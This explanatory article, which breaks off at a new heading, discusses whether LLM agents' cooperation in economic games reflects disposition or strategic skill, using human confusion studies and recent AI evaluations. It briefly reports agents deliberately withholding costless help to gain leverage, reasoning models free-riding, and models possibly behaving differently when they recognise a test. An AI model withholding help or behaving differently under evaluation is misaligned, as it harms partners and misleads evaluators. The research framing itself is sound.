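# Separating cooperative disposition from general capability in AI agents' behavior across games

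## What would it mean for skill to explain an AI agent's cooperation?

AI agents are programs that make decisions and act on someone's behalf. Most now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. As agents come to deal with one another, researchers want to know which will cooperate. They often test this by having agents play simple games from economics, many of which set each player's own gain against the good of the group. An agent's *cooperation rate* is the share of its decisions in a game that are cooperative. Some studies combine the rates from several games into a single *cooperation score*, or correlate them across agents, to see whether some agents are cooperative in general.

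Two agents can both cooperate every time in the same game for different reasons. Suppose the first understands the game and cares what the other player gets, while the second cares only about its own points and has misread the payoff table. Their cooperation rates are identical, but only the first shows a *cooperative disposition*, meaning a tendency to choose what benefits others or the group when the agent understands the options and could do otherwise. The second cooperates because of a lapse in *strategic skill*, which is the ability to read payoffs, predict other players and work out the consequences of a move. Strategic skill is the part of *general capability* used in games, and general capability is whatever makes a model do well on many unrelated tasks.

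### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test of cooperation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this example, each player starts with 1 point, and a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other receives 2. The table lists the agent's points first and its partner's second.

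| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 3), the reward (R = 2), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is also the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The dilemma is that both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

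Changing the payoff table can distinguish the two agents. Suppose the first agent values each of its partner's points at a fraction *w* of its own. By cooperating, it loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, which it values at 2*w*, so it cooperates if *w* is above one half. The second agent mistakes the second number in every cell for its own payoff. It believes that cooperating earns 2 or 3 and defecting earns 0 or 1, so cooperation looks dominant to it. If every number is labeled with its recipient, the first agent still cooperates but the second starts to defect. If the table is instead left unlabeled and the gift shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, a first agent with *w* = 0.6 stops cooperating, since 0.72 is less than 1, while the second keeps cooperating because it still thinks the gift goes to itself.

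Roughly, skill explains an agent's cooperation if changing the agent's skill, but not its disposition, would change its behavior. A second version of the claim is that differences in skill explain why some agents cooperate more than others. If every model misread the payoff table in the same way, lack of skill would explain why they all cooperate, but not the differences between them. Correlations across agents are evidence only about the second version.

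The public goods game is a dilemma for a group. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), an experiment on language-model agents, three players each hold 1 point and either keep it or put it into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three. A contributor gets back only half of its own point, so keeping it is the dominant strategy, yet three contributors end with 1.5 points each and three free-riders with 1. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players.

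In the usual trust game, one player decides how much of a sum to pass to a second player, the amount passed triples, and the second player decides how much to send back. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish first player who expects this passes nothing. *The Memory Curse* uses the name for a different game, in which both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect, so anyone who compares "trust game" scores across studies has to check which game the agents played.

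The stag hunt alters the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gives each player the highest payoff. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should hunt stag if it thinks the chance that its partner will do the same is above three in four. Its cooperation then depends on its prediction of what the partner will do and requires no concern for the partner.

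Everything so far concerns *one-shot* games, in which no later round can reward or punish a choice. In a *repeated* game, the same partners meet for several rounds and see each other's earlier moves. If both know exactly how many rounds there will be, the textbook argument still implies that they should defect throughout. The last round is a one-shot game, so both will defect in it whatever happens in the round before. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People mostly ignore this argument until the final few rounds. John Nash, commenting on a draft by Flood and Dresher, pointed out that in an open-ended game, cooperating until the partner defects and defecting ever after is an equilibrium, provided that another round is likely enough to follow. A competent and wholly selfish agent will thus defect in the one-shot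 game but may cooperate for hundreds of rounds in the repeated one.

Real results can be as hard to interpret as those of the invented pair of agents. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared small open models with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where partners either stayed the same or were reshuffled. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, who can return a favor. Most of the models either cooperated heavily in both conditions or cooperated more when the partners changed. Qwen's cooperation rate was especially stable, while Phi and Llama varied more and sometimes came close to the human pattern. Qwen's rates could reflect generosity to strangers, or a failure to recognize that its partners were strangers or that this ought to matter to a self-interested player.

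### From one game to many

Testing an agent in more games might help separate disposition from skill, since an agent that misreads one payoff table might read the next correctly, whereas a real disposition should show up in every game. This idea comes from research on people. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) used data on more than 7,000 people in four countries to test whether those who cooperate in one game also cooperate in others. It excluded games in which players could benefit from building a reputation. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. In Norway, it was 0.22 between contributions to a public good and gifts in the dictator game, where one player splits money with a stranger who has no say. It was 0.13 between the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.05, which could be chance,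 between the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. The highest correlation between giving and contributing, 0.31, came from an American web sample.

These correlations are weak. Even at 0.31, behavior in one game accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other. But behavior did persist over time. Norwegians who had given nothing in either of two games cooperated at a rate of about 30% some four months later, against roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money. Reigstad and colleagues took this as evidence of a "cooperative phenotype", a stable inclination to pay costs to benefit others. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* reduced behavior across a large set of games to two such inclinations, one to cooperate and one to punish.

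The statistical name for this kind of inclination is a *general factor*: a single unobserved trait that moves many scores at once. How strongly a game's score rises or falls with the trait is the game's *loading*. In the simplest model, with all scores in standard units,

score = loading × trait + noise.

If the noise in one game is uncorrelated with the noise in another, the correlation between the two games equals the product of their loadings on the shared trait. Loadings of 0.5 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.30. The calculation doesn't show what the trait is, so calling it "cooperativeness" is an interpretation that somebody has to defend.

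The rival interpretation is a *confounder*, a third variable that affects two measurements and so makes them correlate without either affecting the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. For AI agents the obvious candidate is general capability. Picture two causes, disposition and capability, with an arrow from each of them to every game. Each score then has two loadings:

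score = *a* × disposition + *b* × capability + noise.

If disposition and capability are unrelated, the correlation between games 1 and 2 is *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂. If both *a*'s are zero, so that disposition plays no part, and capability loads at 0.5 on each game, the correlation is 0.25. That is higher than any correlation Reigstad and colleagues found in Norway between giving and contributing to a public good. A researcher could therefore extract a sizeable general factor of cooperation from agents with no concern for anyone. If capability instead raises cooperation in one game and lowers it in the other, *b*₁*b*₂ is negative and can hide a real disposition.

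Disposition and capability are probably related in practice. The same company trains a model to reason well and to be helpful, often in the same months, and companies that are good at one may be good at the other. One trait may therefore affect the other, or both may depend on how a developer trains its models. Partial correlation removes from each score whatever a benchmark predicts, but it accounts for capability's effects on the scores only as well as the benchmark measures the skill that the games demand.

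Economists have debated this question about people for years. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports an experiment that varied whether players could learn from their own payoffs and whether they could respond to what others in the group gave. Seeing their own payoffs reduced players' contributions the most. Most players also showed confusion about the payoffs, either when playing with computers, which don't benefit from money, or when the experimenters asked them. On this account, much of what looks like altruism comes from selfish people who are still learning the rules.

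Wang and colleagues disagreed, concluding that confusion could not explain cooperation. They made people pass a quiz before playing and classed only 2.5% to 4% of them as misunderstanding the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of Wang's own studies, 74% of the people who had passed the quiz then got another question wrong, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It does not. That study had only 72 people, but in a separate one with 2,042 participants, about 40% failed a comprehension question, again after a quiz. Strømland and Tinghög, two of the four people who wrote this reply, had also written the paper on the cooperative phenotype, so one can evidently believe in a general disposition without dismissing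 confusion. The dictator game supports their case for such a disposition, since it leaves little strategy to be confused about and behavior in it still correlates with behavior in the public goods game. Passing a quiz did not guarantee understanding in people, and there is no obvious reason to trust it more when testing a language model trained on text that explains these same games.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

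AI evaluators draw a similar distinction between *capability*, what a system can do, and *propensity*, what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive but seldom do so, or it may be willing to share but unable to work out how.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. In the usual model of a capability, the chance of success on a task rises with the system's ability and never falls. With a propensity, either too little or too much can lower it. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so success requires a level of risk aversion within some band. The formula multiplies two S-shaped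 curves, one rising at the lower edge of the band and one falling at the upper edge. If the upper edge is moved to infinity, the formula reduces to the usual capability model.

The same paper argues that existing tests of propensity mix it up with capability when the situations vary in difficulty, a problem that also applies to games. Its remedy is to make the questions easy. For example, a model is offered a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101 and asked to pick the one with more money. Any current model can compare the two numbers, so one that picks red shows a preference for red, and raising the blue pot to $200 tests how strong that preference is. This is closely analogous to paying to help a partner. It is less clear how far easy questions can be used with games, because the difficulty of predicting the partner is part of a game like the stag hunt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues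 tested color preference, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, but not cooperation.

A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides scales and test questions for 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, which it defines as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes. It treats altruism, which is valuing other players' gains, and competitiveness as separate traits. An agent can be both highly cooperative and highly competitive, as in team sports. To check the questions, the team had a second model judge which levels of a propensity each one suits, without seeing the intended answer. The model matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. The paper does not yet measure any AI system's cooperativeness.

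There is also a practical reason to distinguish cooperativeness from altruism. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, notes that an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma can be exploited, and that few people would deploy it. A 100% cooperation rate is therefore a doubtful ideal, even when the agent understands what it is doing.

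### False reassurance

Cecilia Elena Tilli, an associate director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in her 2025 essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that running more prisoner's dilemmas is unlikely to help predict how advanced agents will behave. If an agent is not competent at pursuing a goal, its "cooperation" or "defection" may not reflect any strategic intention. Cooperation that results from strategic incompetence gives "false reassurance" to anyone who takes it as a sign of safety.

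Tilli thinks making the games more realistic does not avoid this problem. Results from simple games generalize poorly, and the games are probably in the models' training data. More complicated games make it hard to tell cooperativeness from reasoning ability. Small changes in wording also affect the models' behavior, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

She proposes testing separate properties of agents instead of evaluating them on whole scenarios. These properties include propensities, such as altruism, spite or keeping a commitment to one's own disadvantage, and capabilities, such as modeling another agent's preferences or finding an equilibrium. One line of work would establish how a property affects the way agents' interactions turn out. For instance, an earlier experiment found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what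 would happen if everyone acted the same way. A second line would measure how much of each property a given agent has. Because each property is narrower than a whole scenario, evaluators can test it with many different tasks and have a better chance of holding reasoning ability constant.

Tilli concedes that the proposal faces the same difficulty, since strategic incompetence can distort a test of trustworthiness just as it distorts a prisoner's dilemma. She also concedes that a list of properties could mislead if it omits an important one. She would still use scenario simulations to check predictions made from the properties. Her later workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), also allows for properties that appear only when agents interact, which tests of a single agent would miss.

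Tilli's description of current agents as "not very strategic or goal-oriented" was based on research from 2024 and is now dated. Models have since improved a great deal, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that they have become more alike in competitive play while still differing in how much they cooperate. This makes the warning easier to test. If cooperation came from misreading payoffs, each gain in skill should reduce it, and a safety assessment of this year's model would be a poor guide to next year's. If it came from concern for the other player, it should persist as models understand the game better. If it came from seeing that repeated play rewards cooperation, stronger models might cooperate more, but only while it benefits them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which found that reasoning models become free-riders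 in public goods games, fits the first explanation, although training a model to reason may change its disposition as well as its skill.

Failures to cooperate raise the same question. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help one another without any loss to themselves but often did not. It examined 8,807 pieces of private reasoning from 45 runs and traced the weak performers' failures to deliberate choices, such as withholding something to gain leverage, rather than to misunderstanding. The paper acknowledges that written reasoning may rationalize a choice instead of producing it. It also notes that the agents bargained as if in a market, although unconditional cooperation beats any trading strategy in that setting. An agent can deliberately withhold help and still have misjudged which game it is in, so even an explicit decision to defect may partly reflect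 a lack of skill.

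## How do mistakes and misread payoffs change cooperation rates?

A mistake can raise or lower an agent's cooperation rate, depending on what the agent would have done otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that cares only about its own points should always defect, so any mistake makes it cooperate. An agent that cares enough about its partner should always cooperate, so any mistake makes it defect and look selfish. The table shows how five kinds of mistake affect each agent.

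| Mistake | Selfish agent | Agent with strong concern for its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the partner's points as its own | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Choosing almost at random | Cooperates about half the time | Cooperates about half the time |
| Not noticing that defection always earns it more | May cooperate | Cooperates |
| Mixing its moves to stay unpredictable | Sometimes cooperates | Sometimes defects |
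| Answering as if in a familiar game | Depends on the game it recalls | Depends on the game it recalls |

An agent can read every number correctly and still miss the dominant option. For example, it might compare only mutual cooperation (2 points each) with mutual defection (1 point each) and conclude that cooperation is better. That reasoning is easier to defend when the agent faces an exact copy of itself. An agent might also randomize, which makes sense in rock-paper-scissors because a predictable player loses, but gains a selfish agent nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the partner's best reply is the same whatever the agent does. Language models are particularly prone to mistakes based on familiarity, because their training text is full of discussions of these games. A model may recognize the story and repeat the usual answer without noticing that the payoffs have changed.

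### Two numbers behind one rate

A small model shows how random error and concern for others combine. Let α be the weight an agent puts on each of its partner's points, relative to its own (the *w* of the earlier example). If the partner cooperates, the agent values cooperating at 2 + 2α and defecting at 3. If the partner defects, it values cooperating at 3α and defecting at 1 + α. Cooperating is better by 2α − 1 in both cases, so the agent doesn't have to predict its partner's move. Now suppose that the agent sometimes picks the worse option, but less often when the difference in value is large. A standard formula for its chance of cooperating is

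P(C) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2α − 1))),

where λ is *precision*, meaning how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it picks the better option almost every time. Goeree and colleagues (2002) used the same two ingredients, altruism and error, to model people's contributions to public goods.

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0** | 40% | 12% | under 1% |
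| **α = 0.4** | 48% | 40% | 27% |
| **α = 0.6** | 52% | 60% | 73% |

A wholly selfish, very error-prone agent (α = 0, λ = 0.4) cooperates 40% of the time, and so does a more careful agent with some concern for its partner (α = 0.4, λ = 2). Every combination of α and λ with λ(1 − 2α) = 0.4 gives the same rate, so one cooperation rate cannot identify both parameters, however many games the agent plays. If both agents' precision (λ) rises to 5, the selfish one almost never cooperates, while the other still cooperates 27% of the time.

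Greater precision lowers cooperation only when α is below one half. At α = 0.6, cooperation rises from 60% to 73% as λ goes from 2 to 5. An agent with α = 0.4 also has genuine concern, but it cooperates less as it gets better at acting on its own values, even though its concern doesn't change. A fall in cooperation from one model to its successor therefore doesn't prove that the earlier cooperation came entirely from confusion.

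In this model, a cooperation rate above 50% implies that α is above one half, provided the agent does not systematically misread the payoffs, since λ accounts only for random slips. A selfish agent that mistakes its partner's points for its own sees a 2-point advantage in cooperating. With λ = 2, it cooperates 98% of the time, the same rate as an agent that reads the table correctly and values its partner's points 1.5 times as much as its own.

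Changing the size of the gift relative to its cost helps to separate the parameters, and methods that estimate preferences and errors together depend on such variation. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't help, because in the formula it has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Language models don't follow the formula exactly, though. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs by constants from 0.01 to 1,000 and found that five models' cooperation changed with the scale, in ways that depended on the language of the prompt. Models might read payoffs less reliably in some languages, although the wording of the prompts also differed between languages.

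### Confusion among people

In a public goods game, contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, so a confused player can err only by giving too much. Andreoni (1995) pointed this out in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* and ran the first systematic experiment to separate kindness from confusion. Students played ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Each student had 60 tokens a round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if the player put it in the pool.

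Andreoni ran three versions with 40 students each. The first was the standard game. In the second, pay depended on how a player's earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Free-riding was still the best strategy, but the group could no longer gain from cooperation. In the third, players saw their ranks but collected their ordinary earnings. Contributions averaged 44% of tokens in the standard game, 23% when players only saw their ranks and 13% when rank determined their pay.

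Andreoni counted any contribution under rank-based pay as confusion, and the additional contributions when players saw their ranks but weren't paid by them as kindness. Confusion accounted for 33% of cooperative decisions and kindness for 43%, and the rest could have been either. Confusion's share fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the tenth. However, the method can misclassify people. One student with rank-based pay chose the dominant strategy for half the experiment, then began giving everything away to "give others a chance", and was counted as confused.

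Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used a simpler control. Twenty students played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. The second group knew their partners were computers and learned before every round how much the computers would contribute, so they knew they could not influence it. These students still gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% among students who played with people. If all giving to computers is confusion, then confusion explains 54% of the giving in the game with people.

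Houser and Kurzban also concluded that fading confusion could explain the whole decline in contributions over the ten rounds, whereas Andreoni had attributed the later part to kind players who gave up when others didn't reciprocate. But Houser and Kurzban's human groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so a selfish player might have contributed early to keep the others contributing. That plan cannot work on a computer whose moves are already fixed, so the difference between the two conditions includes strategy as well as kindness.

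Neither experiment shows whether confusion explains why some people cooperate more than others. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) studied this with 72 people in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. Researchers commonly sort players using the strategy method, which asks them how much they would contribute for each amount the rest of the group might contribute. *Free riders* always give nothing, while *conditional cooperators* give more when others give more, which looks like a concern for fairness. When the partners were computers making random contributions, 21% of players were free riders and 50% were conditional cooperators, according to the paper's results as quoted by ZME Science, a science news site. Studies usually find similar shares when people play with other people. Players who misunderstood the game also tended to cooperate more.

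Burton-Chellew said in an Oxford University press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), that many conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would make them money. He doubted that there are fundamentally different social types, and thought it more useful to study when and where people cooperate than who does. If he is right, a correlation between cooperation in two games might show only that the same people are confused in both.

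A much larger study supports him. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people stated their contributions once for human partners and once for computers. They gave computers 89% as much as they gave people, and 76% cooperated conditionally with people while 69% did so with computers. Only 7% matched other people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. Even when the default answers were zeros, 70% of 64 people changed them to give the computers something. The paper suggests that many players mistake the game for something like a stag hunt, where players do earn more by matching what others do.

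People might give to computers without being confused about the payoffs. They might have a habit of cooperating that misfires with machines, or they might not believe that the machines are machines. The 2022 paper replies that the same habit could misfire in any one-shot game with strangers, and that someone who distrusts the laboratory might equally doubt that human partners are human. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats giving to people as a considered choice and giving to computers as a reflex, but it leaves open how much of the giving to computers is confusion. A habit of cooperating would be a kind of disposition, even if it isn't a considered one.

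Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave players more training and found that they contributed significantly more to people than to computers. The researchers attributed the remaining contributions to computers mainly to social norms. But the 2022 study had also found a statistically significant difference, with average contributions of 34% to people and 30% to computers. The two sides disagree about the size of the difference and how to interpret the remaining contributions to computers.

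Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang's team had no comparison group with less training and so could not show that the training reduced confusion. Strømland and colleagues suggested that, even after the training, some players may think their contribution can influence what others give in the same round. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't help interpret a score from players who may already be confused.

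The most direct way to test whether confusion affects cooperation is to explain the game and see whether behavior changes. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told about half of 93 students that contributing nothing would maximize their own income, and why. Those students contributed an average of 8.0 of their 20 points, against 9.2 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only a drop of at least about 3.8 points, so confusion could still have a substantial effect. The explanation also didn't significantly raise comprehension scores, so it is doubtful that the two groups differed much in understanding. More explanation can even reduce understanding. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, an online experiment, 43% of people given short instructions understood both what was best for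 themselves and what was best for the group, compared with 32% of those given long instructions and numerical examples.

### When errors look selfish

Confusion doesn't always increase cooperation, even in a public goods game. Fosgaard and Wengström report that people in their earlier work were confused about what benefits the group as well as about their own interests. Someone who wants to help but doesn't see that contributing helps will give too little. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), which compared the standard game with one that gave players limited information, likewise concluded that errors do not necessarily inflate estimates of cooperation.

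Earlier experiments had found that people who decide quickly contribute more, and some researchers took this to mean that generosity is intuitive. In *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) suspected that fast deciders were instead making more mistakes. They designed one game in which the equilibrium, a selfish player's best contribution, was below the midpoint of the allowed range, and another in which it was above. Fast deciders gave more than slow ones in the first game but less in the second, so moving the equilibrium reversed the apparent effect of errors.

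Fast deciders contributed about the same amount in both games, while slow deciders responded to the change in incentives. An intuitive urge to be generous should have raised contributions in both games. Fast deciders also more often chose amounts that left both themselves and their group worse off, which neither a selfish nor a generous player has reason to do. The pattern held when the experimenters imposed time limits or delays, and across 476 participants in several versions of the games. In one version, a private bonus made full contribution the best choice for the individual as well as the group, and fast deciders again gave less than slow ones.

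The same comparison between games works for AI agents. If a model cooperates 45% of the time in both the prisoner's dilemma and a version where cooperation is best for both players, the simplest explanation is that it isn't responding to the payoffs. Taken alone, the first score would look moderately generous and the second spiteful.

### Do language models understand the payoffs?

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, ran a test of this kind. Their models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, under instructions adapted from an experiment with people, and also played the harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant option. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, showed what the paper calls a Potemkin effect, a failure to apply concepts that a model appears to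 have mastered in benchmarks. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost uniformly in the harmony game, as they should.

The older models still weren't choosing at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about 74% of the time with generous partners and much less with exploitative ones. Their overall cooperation rates ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5, close to what random choice would produce, so an average near 50% can hide a fairly consistent strategy. The two-parameter model would need a different α for each kind of partner to describe this behavior, because changing λ alone never moves a rate from above 50% to below it.

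Even among the newer models, some kept cooperating in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when nobody can retaliate, while others systematically defected. They had all handled the harmony game, so simple misreading of payoffs probably doesn't explain the difference, although a model could have failed to consider which round it was in. De Melo and colleagues note that the two generations differ in training data, scale and safety tuning as well as in reasoning. Three models per generation are also too few to show whether models that understand the payoffs better tend to cooperate less.

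Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In a public goods game, the smaller models contributed more when the prompt framed the game as competitive than when it framed the game as cooperative. The larger models contributed less under the competitive framing, as expected of a player that understood the wording. Comprehension changed the direction of the framing effect here, so an average over all six sizes would show very little effect.

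Larger models also responded more to what others gave. For each extra token that the others contributed on average, the model with 1.5 billion parameters added 0.12 to 0.23 of a token, and the largest added 0.47 to 0.70. People who cooperate conditionally add 0.5 to 0.7. Many people misunderstand the game and match contributions even when their partners are computers. A model trained on human writing could learn this misunderstanding along with people's sense of fairness, so the larger models' stronger response may not reflect better understanding.

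The largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens, out of 20, when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when the prompt explicitly marked the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo infers that the model had learned a general association between open-ended games and cooperation, and was not working out what the last round implied. A model that wanted to help its group would also contribute in the last round, but it would have less reason to contribute more because a game was open-ended. The two results together therefore favor Teo's interpretation, at least for this model family, which is now old.

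The same study included a game with no cooperation in it, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and try to match two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly, everyone guesses 0. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when Teo ran it in a heavily compressed form and about 45 with milder compression. Teo treats the low guess as an artifact of the compression. Such an error can look like strategic skill because it lands near the equilibrium, just as a damaged model that always answered "defect" would look like a rational free-rider.

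Teo's theoretical paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), argues more generally that language models retrieve the solutions of well-known games from their training text instead of computing them, and predicts that models will play these games as textbooks recommend. One result in its survey fits this prediction poorly. The textbook answer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never to cooperate, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Training text contains both praise for cooperation and proofs that defection is dominant, so recall could lead a model to cooperate or to defect.

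The paper proposes paraphrasing a game to see whether the model's choices stay the same. If a model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma but defects when the same payoffs appear in a story about two warehouses, it was probably not working from the payoffs alone. The reverse test keeps the two prisoners but changes the payoffs so that cooperation becomes the dominant option. If the model still defects and explains that defection is always the rational choice, it has misread the game by relying on the familiar story.

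## Do agents cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium?

Rewording a game or changing its payoffs can show whether an agent is basing its choices on the payoffs. Another test keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the *continuation probability*, δ, which is the chance that another round follows the current one. If δ is high, even a wholly selfish agent may have a reason to cooperate, because its partner can punish it later. An agent that cooperates only when δ is high therefore appears to be acting strategically. Cooperation at a low δ needs another explanation, such as concern for the partner or a mistake, because the threat of punishment is too weak to matter.

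### When cooperation pays a selfish agent

Suppose the partner plays *grim trigger*, meaning that it cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates earns R in every round it reaches. The first round is certain, the second has probability δ, the third δ², and so on, so the agent expects R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects from the start earns T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

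R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ δ\* = (T − R)/(T − P).

δ\* is the *cooperation threshold*, the lowest continuation probability at which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. Milder punishments can only raise it, because a partner cannot hold a player to less than P. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.50. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, another common choice, it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.50.

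Above the threshold, cooperation can still be a bad bet. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every δ, and an agent that tries to cooperate with a constant defector loses P − S in the first round. If the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, cooperating pays only when

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

Economists call cooperation *risk-dominant* above this stricter threshold, which is δ = 0.67 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and δ = 0.60 with 5, 3, 1 and 0. Between the two thresholds, cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one, like hunting the stag in a stag hunt. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6, a selfish agent should cooperate only if it believes there is at least a two-in-three chance that its partner plays grim trigger. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.75, a one-in-three chance is enough.

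### Cooperation on both sides of the threshold

A researcher can have the same agent play at a δ below both thresholds and at a δ above both, then record the cooperation rate at each δ and the difference between the two rates. The table gives idealized results for five invented agents playing a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Agent | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.75 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead, expects its partner to reciprocate | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
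| Selfish, plans ahead, expects its partner to defect | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Values its partner's points as much as its own | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A large difference is good evidence that an agent responds to incentives, but responding to them takes some strategic skill. The agent has to notice δ, anticipate punishment and weigh later rounds against the current one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves a version of this. An agent that only predicts its partner's next move and responds to it will settle into an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, the agent must infer its partner's whole strategy and compare plans for the rest of the game. Simulations with a small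 open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, matched the theory.

A small difference is much harder to interpret, since four different agents in the table have a difference of zero. The cooperation rate below the threshold helps distinguish them. It is closer to a measure of disposition, because a selfish agent that understands the game has no reason to cooperate there. Optimism about the partner can't easily explain such cooperation either, since defection there is profitable even against a partner certain to punish it forever.

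But errors can still explain it, as the random agent shows, and a low rate doesn't rule out concern for others. Let α again be the weight an agent puts on its partner's points. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, its personal threshold is (1 − 2α)/(2 − α), which is 0.50 for a selfish agent, 0.33 at α = 0.2 and 0.13 at α = 0.4. An agent with α = 0.4 defects in the one-shot game but may cooperate at δ = 0.25, where a selfish agent would not. A study could detect this agent's concern for others by testing several values of δ below 0.50, but not by testing only δ = 0.

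Above the threshold, the cooperation rate depends heavily on what the agent expects from its partner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that game theory predicts little there, because if δ is high enough, almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than P on average can be an equilibrium. The paper concludes that observed cooperation shows which equilibrium a learning algorithm selected. It also argues that an experiment finding defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the algorithm. That claim is slightly too strong for comparing agents, because an agent that ignored δ would not have produced this pattern.

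### How people respond

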